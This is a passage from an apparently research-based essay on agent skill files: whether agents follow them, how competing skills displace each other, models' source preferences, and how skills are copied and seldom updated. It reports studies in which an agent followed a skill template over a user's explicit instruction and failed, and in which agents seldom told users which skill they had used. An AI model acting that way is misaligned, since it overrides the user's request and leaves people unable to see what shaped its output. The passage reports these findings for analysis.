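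Before running any tests, Yan and colleagues listed the requirements in each skill that a competent model would not usually meet unprompted, such as a ban on a particular command. They then checked the first three that applied to the task. With that skill installed and no competing skill, agents met 57.3% of these requirements. This figure includes the runs in which the agent never used the skill, about 30% of the total, so the unmet requirements reflect both unopened files and ignored instructions. When the researchers instead installed a different skill for the same job, agents still met 46.3% of the first skill's requirements, a difference of 11 percentage points on this measure.

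Agents do obey some instructions, and the results can go beyond what the author intended. In *OpenSkillEval*, skills with many "must" and "never" rules tended to produce more uniform designs. One slide-making skill, frontend-slides, limits how many elements fit on a slide, and agents that used it left content out when the source material was dense. The layout rule therefore affected what the audience would read. A digest skill that allows five stories of forty words each would force similar cuts.

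A skill can also affect a run without being followed. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models coding and mathematics problems with a tool for searching a small library of skills, then ran the same problems without the tool. They looked only at the problems for which a model had fetched a skill. If *b* of these *n* problems were solved only with the tool and *c* only without it, the effect of using skills is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. In a hypothetical case with 50 such problems, 4 solved only with the tool and 9 only without it, the effect would be −10 percentage points.

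An apparent gain from fetching skills can turn out to be a loss when a model is compared with itself on the same problems without the tool. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.2 points higher where it had fetched a skill than where it hadn't. But it had been fetching skills for problems it could already solve, and it scored 39.4 points lower than it did on the same problems without the tool.

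Cho and Park looked more closely at two models, examining cases where a right answer turned wrong after the model fetched a skill. Most often, the final answer showed no clear sign of the skill's content. Replacing the skills with irrelevant ones or meaningless filler also lowered both models' results, so extra text apparently disrupted them whether or not they followed it. The problems were short and many of the 17 models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents, but the distinction between fetching a skill and following it still holds.

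### Gains, losses and overridden requests

On average, skills help a great deal in one large benchmark and hardly at all in another. SkillsBench tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in eight fields. Carefully chosen skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Media and content production had one of the largest gains, from 23.3% to 47.4%, though it included only five tasks. When agents had to write their own skills first, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed confidently worded advice that was wrong.

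Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started from skills instead of tasks. They took 98 public software engineering skills, wrote ten requirements to suit each one, and ran every requirement with and without the skill in four combinations of model and harness, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. With the skills, the share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. They found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills, although ten requirements per skill is too few to detect a small one.

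The two results are compatible because a skill can only add what the model would otherwise leave out. SkillsBench kept tasks on which skills made a difference, while the agents in the other study passed most checks without help.

The most helpful skill in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, viper-configuration, explains Viper, a library that programs use to read their settings. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, but only 20 of the 40 without it did. In the other 20, agents tended to write their own code to read settings. So the skill settled the choice between the two approaches in every run, and the score rose by 17.7 points. But Han and colleagues had written the requirements from the skill, so agreeing with its author counted as success, and a news digest has no comparable requirements to check it against.

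An agent can also follow a skill even when it conflicts with the user's request. In one task, the user asked for four workflow files (scripts that run automatically when a project changes) in a folder called `ci/`. The github-actions-templates skill included a template for this kind of file, with a different folder written on its first line. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in `ci/` and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the template's folder, even changing a reference elsewhere to match, and failed 14 of the 16 checks.

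Any sensible ranking would put a specific user instruction above a template, but this case shows how strongly an example can influence an agent when it closely resembles the task. If the digest skill contained a sample with ten national stories, an agent might produce ten national stories for someone who had asked for five local ones. The case wasn't a clean test of the chain of command, because the researchers used a command at the start of the prompt to load the skill, so both the request and the skill came in through the user.

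Such failures are uncommon. In 118 of the 3,920 pairs, or 3%, the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In 39 of those, the required file was missing or in the wrong place when the agent had the skill, but never in the matching runs without the skill. Han and colleagues advise skill authors to prefer general guidance over templates with fixed paths and values.

The same skill text can have opposite effects in different products. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses. On about 37% of the tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine model-harness combinations and hurt others. The run records suggest this is partly because a procedure that one agent carries out easily can burden another that struggles to implement it. An author who tests a skill only on their own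 agent can't be sure how it will work on someone else's.

None of these scores measures editorial judgment. Han and colleagues deliberately left out subjective skills, and SkillsBench includes only tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. A program can check that a digest has five stories and working links, but not whether the water contract story should have come first.

### When two skills do the same job

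Many adopters have more than one skill that could handle a request. Yan and colleagues reconstructed the skills that Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills sits alongside another that does the same job. In most of these pairs, the installed skill encodes conventions, such as a team's format for describing changes, and a capable model could do the task without them. A rule for ranking news stories is one such convention.

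The researchers tested 312 pairs with three Claude models. Adding a similar skill cut the use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. The share of tasks completed didn't fall, but adherence to the requirements found only in the original skill fell by 5.6 points. A smaller check with OpenAI's models in Codex found a similar drop in use.

One project had a skill called checkpoint for saving notes on unfinished work. Its author forbids the agent to commit changes to the project's history. With only this skill installed, the agent wrote the note and stopped. After the researchers added a similar skill, the agent used that one and committed the work, and both runs counted as complete.

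When a user's personal skill and a project's skill have the same name, Claude Code gives priority to the personal one, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI give priority to the project's, and Codex lists both. The Agent Skills guide nevertheless calls the project-first rule a universal convention. Suppose a newsroom puts a skill called news-digest in its shared project, and a reporter already has a personal skill with that name. Claude Code leaves the newsroom's version out of the model's catalogue, so the model uses the reporter's criteria instead.

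When the skills have different names, the model chooses between them based on their descriptions and tends to keep its choice. In 97% of the runs where agents opened the similar skill first, they had not yet changed any file. The researchers confirmed that this first choice matters by adding a hook that blocked the similar skill and pointed the agent to the original. The agent switched in 96% of cases, and adherence returned to the level of runs that had opened the original first.

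Users seldom learn which skill the agent used. In the 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the original, the agent named the skill it had used in only one final reply. Across all runs with two similar skills, it did so 7.7% of the time, and it never asked the user to choose. Yan and colleagues cite a public complaint from a developer who asked for a project's skill and got a personal copy with the same name, which acted on an unrelated project. The developer found out only by reading the output. With two digest skills, reading the output might not reveal which one ran, because either would produce a plausible list of the morning's news.

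## What the agent would choose without the skill

If the stranger uninstalls the digest skill and asks for the morning's news again, the agent still has to choose which story to put first and which outlet's account to rely on. It makes those choices using leanings the model acquired in training. A skill's influence is therefore the difference between what the agent chooses with the skill and what it would choose without it.

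Researchers have measured source preference more closely than any other model leaning. It is a model's tendency to favour information because of who published it, even when the content is the same. Two detailed studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether instructions can reduce it, which matters here because a skill consists mostly of instructions.

### The same story under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six companies, mostly small models from 2024 and 2025. For the news experiments, the researchers generated pairs of articles that told the same story in different words, and put an outlet's name on each. Acting as a news editor, the model picked the article it would rather publish, based on journalistic standards. The researchers paired every outlet with every other outlet equally often and controlled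 for the order of the articles. A model that judged only the text would have chosen each outlet about half the time.

Most of the models favored some outlets over others. The researchers measured this by computing the share of comparisons that each outlet won and how widely those shares varied. On a set of American political outlets, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 21 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 8 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Model size doesn't fully explain these differences. Two models built on the same Llama base had standard deviations of 19 and 4, so the later stages of training also matter.

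Models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking, perhaps because they were trained on much the same web pages. The stranger may therefore get similar favourites after switching to another company's model.

Asking the agent which outlets it prefers isn't a reliable way to find out which ones it will choose. Khan and colleagues also had the models rank sources directly, and how well these rankings matched the models' actual choices varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini, for instance, seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing articles.

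Some of the preferences are sensible. When picking papers for a seminar, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others are hard to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it saw the service's name, but in only 53% when it saw the service's X handle.

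### Three articles about one event

The same researchers then used real news from AllSides, a site that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each major event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read all three articles and chose one. The researchers tested six conditions: with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, with an added instruction against bias, and with the names swapped between articles in three different ways.

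Showing or swapping the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and still chose right-leaning articles when these carried such an outlet's name. Khan and colleagues conclude that part of what earlier work had described as political bias in models is a preference for particular publishers. The smallest models chose much the same articles in every condition.

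The instruction against bias included "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". It also told the model to look for a well-rounded view and evidence for the article's claims. The instruction had little effect, and sometimes the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. Someone writing a news skill could easily add a sentence like this and believe they had dealt with the problem.

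### When a worse item wins

In those tests the researchers supplied the articles, but an agent usually finds its own material, which varies in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agent models on 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. The agents searched the live web, saw up to ten results at a time and chose which ones to show the user. The models include newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, though none is a company's largest. The requests did not cover news.

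To separate the source from the item, the researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements of the request. They also reran each list until every item had appeared in every position. From these comparisons they estimated a strength *r* for each site, with the average site set at 1. Suppose one item comes from a site of strength *r* and the other from an average site. The chance that the agent selects only the first is proportional to *r*, the chance that it selects only the second is proportional to 1, and the chance of a tie (both or neither) is proportional to *ν*√*r*, where *ν* reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the first chance minus the second:

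*τ* = (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1 + *ν*√*r*)

For example, if *r* and *ν* are both 2, then *τ* is about 0.17, so the agent selects items from that site about 17 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average site.

Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most common sites in each domain, the preference was statistically significant in 110 of 144 combinations of model and site, with a median of +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to fade by itself.

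Song and colleagues next paired items so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They measured how often the agent chose the worse item when it selected exactly one of the two.

| Where the worse item came from | Where the better item came from | Worse item won (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A favoured site | An avoided site | 68% |
| A neutral site | A neutral site | 19% |
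| An avoided site | A favoured site | 2% |

"Worse" here reflects only a second model's check of the requirements against each result's title and a short extract. A Facebook post and a Booking.com page might both mention a pool, but someone who wants a room may reasonably prefer the page that takes bookings. The researchers partly answered this objection with a relabelling test, in which they swapped the web addresses of two equally suitable items and kept the text fixed. Items did better with the favoured address for every model in every domain, by 19 to 65 points in shopping and 9 to 21 points in scholarly search. The differences for accommodation were smaller, and for three models they weren't statistically significant.

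### Telling a model to ignore the source

Khan and colleagues describe their attempts to make models disregard source preferences as largely ineffective, while Song and colleagues report that a prompt can reduce the preference. The two teams tried different kinds of instruction, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

Song's team had noticed that agents filled gaps in a listing with assumptions about the shop. When a user wanted a shirt for under $50 and neither listing gave a price, one agent chose Walmart's because of "typical Walmart pricing". The researchers tried three remedies on pairs of equally suitable products, one from a favoured retailer and one from an avoided retailer. The table shows how often five models chose the favoured retailer's product; a model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

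| Model | No remedy | Same acceptable price added to both | Told that the web address has no relation to price | Told that the avoided retailer is usually cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

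Telling the model that the address was irrelevant to the price had almost no effect, much like the AllSides instruction. Supplying the price or the opposite assumption helped, but four of the five models still chose the favoured retailer's product most of the time after either remedy. The opposite assumption also requires someone to know in advance which retailer the model avoids, and then to tell the model something that may not be true.

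Khan's team also had a success, in a test where models chose between Amazon sellers. When told to choose by price, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to choose by delivery speed, it picked the fastest 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. In both studies, instructions to set an assumption aside failed, but instructions that gave the model another basis for its choice had some effect.

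The designs still differ in ways that matter for news. The AllSides instruction covered any preconception about an outlet, and the models had whole articles to judge. The instruction in the shopping test covered only price, so a model could follow it and still favour Walmart for its delivery or returns. Someone can also look up a missing price, but no single fact settles which of three articles about an election is best to publish.

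Retraining worked better than any prompt. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding the choice of the better one. When an invented retailer supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products, even though the training never rewarded the name itself. When the researchers balanced the pairs between Amazon and its rivals, an existing preference for Amazon fell from 54%–63% to about 50%. The author of a skill can't do this, because a skill doesn't change the model's training.

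### The ranking that is already there

Amditis's table of evidence ranks official documents above news coverage, and news coverage above social media posts. Models tend to use a similar order without the table. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, attributed to invented sources. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models put government and regulatory sources first, while the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5, put people with a direct stake first.

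Even without Amditis's table, then, most of these models would probably favour the police report over the bystander's video.

The unwritten ranking is also easy to change. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's claim twice, all 13 models shifted towards it and away from the government's version. The researchers then told the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard "simple repetition", which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a sourcing rule in a skill. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. An agent compiling a digest will often find one claim on a dozen sites that copied it from each other. A rule about independent sources, like the one in *Journalism Skill*, therefore addresses a real weakness but may only partly correct it.

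Models are less discerning about individual outlets. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. The site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models revised their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, but that was still small. Simple instructions, such as to rate the source's reliability before answering, helped somewhat.

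A model's choice of sources can also have a political lean. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares three models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets' reliability. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. When they erred, they tended to rate right-leaning outlets as unreliable when NewsGuard didn't, and to rate centrist and left-leaning ones too generously. If a skill's only guidance is "use reliable sources", the model has to judge which sources are reliable, and it may make similar errors.

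An agent's leanings affect what it counts as news as well as which sources it uses. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini roughly matched people's ratings of newsworthiness. The reporter who used the system found it less helpful for finer judgments, such as whether an item was novel or worth the time to report.

### What a written rule can replace

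None of these experiments tested a published editorial skill, and only some used news. They show that models have leanings and that some instructions shift them. They don't show what happens when an agent with such leanings loads the journalist's digest skill, so any claim about that is an inference.

How much a skill changes the agent's choices depends on which way the model already leans. Suppose the skill has a rule to use the local paper's account whenever there is one. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the agent opens the skill and applies the rule, and *m* the share in which the model would have picked the local paper anyway. With the skill installed, the local paper's share is *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*, so the skill adds *q*(1 − *m*). Take *q* = 0.6 as an example. The figure is invented, but earlier tests did find that agents leave many of a skill's instructions undone.

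- If the model alone would pick the local paper 20% of the time, the share rises to 68%. The skill has added 48 points, but an adopter who read the rule and expected the local paper every time gets another outlet in about a third of cases.
- If the model alone would pick it 90% of the time, the share rises to 96%. The agent seems to follow the rule almost perfectly, although the skill has added only 6 points.

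In practice, the rule and the model's leaning would also combine within a single choice, such as whether a local website counts as a paper.

Even so, the ranking may be worth writing down, because an adopter can dispute a written rule but not a preference that the model may misreport. The experiments also suggest how to word it. "Lead with the outlet that had a reporter in the courtroom" gives the model a criterion, as "choose on price" did, whereas "be neutral about sources" resembles the instructions that failed. A numerical reliability score could dominate one adopter's digest and barely affect another's, depending on the model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models that a source had chosen a particular answer, which was wrong, and varied the source's stated accuracy. As that figure rose from 20% to 90%, the share of correct answers that Gemma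 abandoned for the source's answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. For GPT-5.4 it rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%, and for Qwen it hardly changed.

The argument against a written ranking is that, if it is only partly effective, an adopter may take it for the whole explanation of what the agent prefers and stop looking for the rest. It can also be worse than the model's own preferences that it replaces. Song and colleagues found that the sites models favoured tended to offer more suitable items on average, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78 for the most common sites. The models in Khan's study changed their preferred journal with the subject of the paper, which a fixed table of sources can't do. Schuster and colleagues think no single ranking is right in every context, since institutions can be captured and individuals sometimes know better. This applies to both the journalist's ranking and the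 model's.

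## How skills are copied, and how seldom they are revised

Suppose the digest skill ranks police statements above bystanders' videos. After one police account is discredited, the journalist reverses the order and publishes a new version. The stranger's agent will keep using the old ranking until somebody replaces the stranger's copy, which usually doesn't happen.

Most ways of sharing a skill give the adopter a separate copy, and the author may never learn that the copy exists. A skill that a colleague shares inside Claude is an exception, because Anthropic delivers the author's later changes to the adopter.

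### How people get a copy

The simplest way to copy a skill is through a registry, where one command copies the skill's folder into the adopter's own files. Many developers skip the registry and copy a folder straight from someone else's repository (a project's files and their recorded history, usually on GitHub). Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, point out that skills have no package manager, the program that records which version of an ordinary software component a project uses and fetches newer ones.

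A developer can also fork a repository, which copies the whole project to their own account. The technical writer Tom Johnson explains in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Forking and sharing skills* that a fork is a snapshot, so it doesn't receive the original author's improvements unless the new owner merges them by hand. For a small disagreement, such as title case versus sentence case, Johnson suggests a thin wrapper instead, which is a second skill that runs the original and then applies a few overrides. He advises forking when the disagreement is about what "good" looks like. Under that advice, an adopter who rejected the journalist's whole idea of news would fork the skill, and would give up the journalist's later corrections along with the judgments.

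In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 216,938 skills, including 90,984 that they copied from public GitHub repositories. They generated just over half of the library from journals, documentation and other sources. The copied skills bypassed the quality check that the generated ones had to pass. The skills come in bundles, and a single command can detect a project's type and install the matching bundles. Sha and colleagues describe this as invisible to the end user, which is convenient for programming tips. But if a bundle included a digest skill, the adopter would not have chosen the skill or its ranking of sources.

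An agent can also read many existing skills and write a new one from them. Johnson did this with 38 skills for writing release notes, the summaries of changes in a new version of a product. Engineers at Johnson's organisation had written most of them. The comparison produced seven common patterns, which could form the basis of a general skill. Most of the 38 dealt with picking out what matters from long lists of bugs and changes, so the patterns included editorial judgments about what readers need to know.

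Johnson argues that a skill distilled this way is better than any one person could have written, because dozens of people had solved the same problem independently. That may well be true inside one company. But on public GitHub, where about half of all skill files are copies of another, an agent that sampled twenty digest skills might count one author's ranking of sources a dozen times and report it as common practice. Johnson also describes a less deliberate version, in which an agent building a skill searches the company's code for similar skills and borrows from them. A judgment can then end up in the new skill without anyone choosing it.

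### Who copies from whom

In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) tried to trace where repositories got their skills, because a list of the repositories that hold a skill doesn't show this. Seddik used the dated change history of every SKILL.md file in the GitSkills dataset. Leaving out forks and files older than the format left 2,193,119 adoptions in 259,596 repositories, where an adoption is one repository acquiring one skill.

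Git, which keeps these histories, records changes in batches called commits. Seddik inferred that skills were copied from an earlier repository when a single commit added ten or more skill files and that repository already held at least half of the ones that weren't new. Smaller additions have no source in this analysis, so a person who copied only the journalist's skill would appear as an adopter with no link to anyone.

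Nearly two thirds of the repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other. Among the rest, almost all the copies come from a few repositories, and people mostly take whole catalogues from them. In a model that Seddik fitted to the data, a repository with twice as many past copies is about three times as likely to be the source of the next bundle, other things being equal. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 adopters over twelve generations of copies.

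GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, do little to identify the repositories that people copy skills from. Seddik ranked repositories using only data from before 1 April 2026, then counted the copies people made from them afterwards. Ranking repositories by how often people had already copied from them captured four times as many later copies as ranking them by stars. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects, not catalogues.

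These results give little support for treating a high star count as a sign that many people have tried a skill and approve of its judgments. A high copy count isn't good evidence of approval either, since someone who takes a hundred skills at once has probably not read how a given one ranks sources.

The concentration does make checking easier. Seddik estimates that reviewing the 100 repositories the model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars. These were security risks, such as instructions to run dangerous commands, but anyone studying which editorial rules agents are picking up could start with the same repositories.

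Finding the author of a rule is harder. Seddik checked the method against 1,534 folders where an installer had recorded the skill's source and date. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, but the method identified the recorded source in only 26.7%, because it attributes copied skills to whichever earlier repository held the most of them, usually a catalogue. The network therefore shows who distributed a skill, so an adopter who wanted to ask why the videos ranked so low might reach someone who had never read it.

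Only 20.9% of the copies followed a later edit of their source. At that rate, if a hundred repositories had copied the journalist's skill, about 21 would pick up the reversed ranking. Seddik also looked at groups of repositories that held identical versions of a skill. When a group changed, all its members moved to the same new version in just 11.1% of cases, although this was more likely when one owner controlled all the copies.

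### Exact copies and near-copies

Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in public repositories in July 2026, and 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file. Among the files Sha and colleagues collected, a skill for creating and editing PowerPoint files appeared unchanged in 41 repositories. Other duplicates were files that a program had generated and nobody had filled in, including a rule that still read "Insert overview text here".

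Exact matching misses edited copies. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a detector that compares two skills' headers, prose and code separately and combines the results into one score. They ran it on 137,470 skills listed by SkillsMP, a site that indexes skills from public repositories. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

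In a fourth study, *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) looked at software projects that use skills instead of collecting them. They left out forks, collections and projects with fewer than ten stars, then matched the remaining skills by name and text to those on skills.sh. The rates differ a good deal across the four studies because the teams counted different things.

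| Study | Skills examined | Share that are copies or near-copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destefanis and colleagues | 3,797,117 files in public GitHub repositories | 50.5% identical to another file |
| Zhu and colleagues | 137,470 listings on SkillsMP | 14.6% exact duplicates, 66.8% similar to another skill |
| Sha and colleagues | 90,052 skills from a search of GitHub | 26.9% near-duplicates |
| Gao and colleagues | 23,199 skills in ordinary projects | 16.0% matched to a skill on skills.sh |

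The low figure for ordinary projects fits Seddik's finding that catalogues account for most of the copying. It also means that the 50.5% reflects collectors more than people who use skills in their work, and many of the copied files may be in archives that no agent opens.

Similarity also doesn't prove copying, as Zhu and colleagues warn, because two people can write much the same instructions for the same task. Two similar skills may also not share the line that matters. Zhu's team started from 938 skills that contained security-relevant code, such as commands for breaking into a website, and followed 16,587 links to similar skills. Only 16% of these similar skills contained the same kind of code. A skill that closely resembles the journalist's could likewise rank sources differently, or not at all.

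Identical files can also have different effects. One of the duplicates in Sha's harvest contains only an instruction to follow another file, `workflow.md`, which could differ between folders. FMouse's digest skill keeps its rules for ranking sources in a second file, so someone who copied only SKILL.md would leave the rules behind. GitSkills doesn't show how often this happens, because Destefanis and colleagues collected the supporting files for only one copy of each distinct skill.

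### What adopters change

Gao and colleagues compared each reused skill with the registry version it came from. After excluding skills unrelated to software engineering, they had 2,462 pairs. In 1,841 of them, about three quarters, the adopter had copied the skill almost word for word.

By May 2026, adopters had made no local changes to 53% of the reused skills. For 40.2% of these unedited copies, the registry version had changed since the adopter took it. That amounts to roughly 520 skills, or a fifth of all those reused. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62.3% of the copies diverged from the new original instead of incorporating the update.

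The researchers read 188 of the altered copies to see what people changed when they first adopted a skill. Nearly half (48.9%) had a new layout. In 17.6%, the adopter had edited information about where the skill came from, typically by deleting the licence and the author's name. Others fitted the skill to their own project. For example, one adopter replaced the Hilt library in an Android app skill with Koin, which their project already used.

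Adopters less often changed what the agent should or shouldn't do. They revised recommendations or prohibitions in 30.9% of the altered copies, or about 8% of all reused skills, since only a quarter had been altered when adopted. In 1.6% of the altered copies, they rewrote instructions on how the agent should deal with the user. Gao and colleagues conclude that skill authors should take particular care over such rules, because adopters rarely revise them.

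The true share of unchanged copies is probably lower than these figures, because a heavily rewritten or renamed copy wouldn't match its original. The skills were at most a few months old, and none was a news skill, since the analysis covered only software engineering.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined all 67,264 public forks of six popular skill repositories. After the researchers discarded forks last updated within five minutes of their creation, 6,516 remained. Further filtering left 1,126 cases in which someone had changed an existing skill. In about 38 of these (3.4%), the fork's owner had added their own preferences or defaults.

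The 38 may not include every change of judgment. A quarter of the 1,126 cases involved rules of behavior, and one category of these was setting an order of precedence among rules or sources. The stranger would want to make this kind of change to the journalist's ranking. It isn't among the ten most common types of change, so it occurred in at most 9.2% of cases. The six repositories mostly serve programmers, and one of them supplied 61.6% of the cases.

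All these studies depend on public records, so they miss private edits. Someone could install a skill, move videos above police statements in SKILL.md and never publish the change. People who install skills for personal use may edit them more often than the figures suggest. But developers who keep public repositories are used to editing text files and tracking versions. If they seldom change a skill, less technical adopters are unlikely to change theirs more often.

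### How often authors revise their own skills

Even an adopter who installs every new version depends on the author to produce one. Huang and colleagues, whose study of 84,200 skills supplied the earlier figures on what skills contain, also counted how often people changed them. After their creation, 58.5% of the skills had fewer than five changes, and 4% had more than twenty. Changes usually came close together, with 83.1% following the previous change within a week and only 6.0% after more than a month. The researchers suggest that people adjust a skill quickly in response to early use and then leave it.

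Huang and colleagues left out skills with three commits or fewer, so their sample overstates how often skills are revised. About 36% of the skills they first collected had no second substantive commit. Most of the frequently revised ones came with scripts, documents or other project files, and the researchers think people update these skills because the surrounding project keeps changing. A digest skill has no surrounding project, so its author has less reason to revise it.

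Revision doesn't necessarily remove a skill's weaknesses. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) reports on 238 skills, of which 142 changed after their first commit. An automated detector checked every version of those 142 for departures from published advice on writing skills, such as omitting a step to check the result. Weaknesses rarely disappeared once introduced. One of the most common, found in 77% of the 238 skills, was giving the agent no way to ask a person for feedback. Such a skill doesn't prompt the agent to check with the stranger before applying the journalist's ranking. The detector was wrong fairly often, with a precision of 0.79, so the percentages are approximate.

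Huang and colleagues describe a skill called deep-research that had a built-in step to check for updates after each task. Its maintainer removed the step because it ran too often and wasted effort, but the removal made it harder to keep the skill current.

### What authors leave in

Authors often write skills for their own use and publish them later, with some details specific to their own setup still in the text. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed exact duplicates and ran 31 automatic checks on the remaining 138,133 skill files from 20,556 repositories. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files. Many of the defects are trivial, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading, which occurred in 44.3% of the files.

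About 5.8% of the skills made local assumptions by naming a specific AI model, using a file path from one platform or calling a command that exists on only one operating system, such as the Mac's `pbcopy`. Some files included paths from the author's own computer, and a few published skills contained working passwords for online services. Similarly, Seddik noticed that skills copied into other agents' folders often named tools that only Claude Code provides.

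Zhang and colleagues offer the possible explanation that many public skills began as a single conversation in which a developer solved a problem with an agent and then saved the result. They call this a hypothesis and didn't test it. If it is right, a published digest skill could contain whatever its author wanted on one morning. An instruction such as "Put the rail strike first" might be sensible during the strike and odd a year later.

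The detectors search mainly for recognisable text strings and structural features, so they can find `pbcopy`. Such patterns would not reveal that a list of "reliable local outlets" covers only Chicago, or that its author considers business news more important than crime. The 5.8% therefore includes only the local assumptions that are easiest to detect, and omits those most likely to affect a news digest.

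Local knowledge also helps make a skill good. Zhang and colleagues read 419 skills that had passed every check and came from very popular repositories. These skills consistently recorded the conventions of a particular project or service, which a model couldn't have guessed, instead of general advice. An author who removed everything local from the digest skill might leave little worth installing.

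### Earlier copying of code

Programmers copied each other's work long before skills existed, and several studies have examined the copies. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) examined 428 million files in four programming languages on GitHub, excluding forks, and found only 85 million distinct ones. In JavaScript, 6% of files were distinct, largely because developers had stored whole libraries of other people's code inside their own projects. Bulk copying also accounts for most of the duplication in the catalogues of skills in Seddik's network.

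People who copy others' work often leave out the credit. Some adopters in Gao's study deleted authors' names from skills, and programmers were already reusing code without credit years earlier. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, requires people who reuse code from its answers to credit the source. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2019) estimated that at most a quarter of copied snippets had the required attribution. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted to copying without attribution, and about two thirds didn't know what the licence required.

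People are now turning Stack Overflow answers into skills too. Sha and colleagues generated 1,162 skills from them and kept each source's address in the published bundle so that users can meet the terms of the licence. But they removed the address from the text the agent reads, to stop it from repeating outdated or invented links, so the agent has no indication of who gave the advice.

Old versions also persist. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2019) found 153 snippets that someone had clearly copied to the site from established open-source projects. The original projects had since changed the code for 100 of them, and ten of these outdated snippets had harmful bugs.

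Copied skills appear to be updated less often than copied code. Seddik compares the 20.9% of skill copies that follow an edit to their source with an earlier finding that copied code files take in security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a security fix is more urgent than the average edit, and many edits to a skill may not be worth copying. The gap could also narrow as tools for managing skills improve.

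### Prompt libraries

Shared prompts are the closest precursor to skills, since they are also instructions to a model in ordinary language. One of the best-known collections is *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, which the developer Fatih Akın started on GitHub in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The list credited people who contributed prompts by username, but its licence waives copyright, so anyone who copied a prompt could leave out the contributor's name.

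The prompts in it were short, often a single paragraph asking the model to act as a travel guide or a Linux terminal, and a user could read one in a few seconds. One asks the model to act as a journalist and follow journalistic ethics, without specifying which principles or what to do when they conflict. A prompt like that leaves most of the editorial judgments to the model, while a skill such as rysweet's 43-kilobyte guide has room for hundreds of them.

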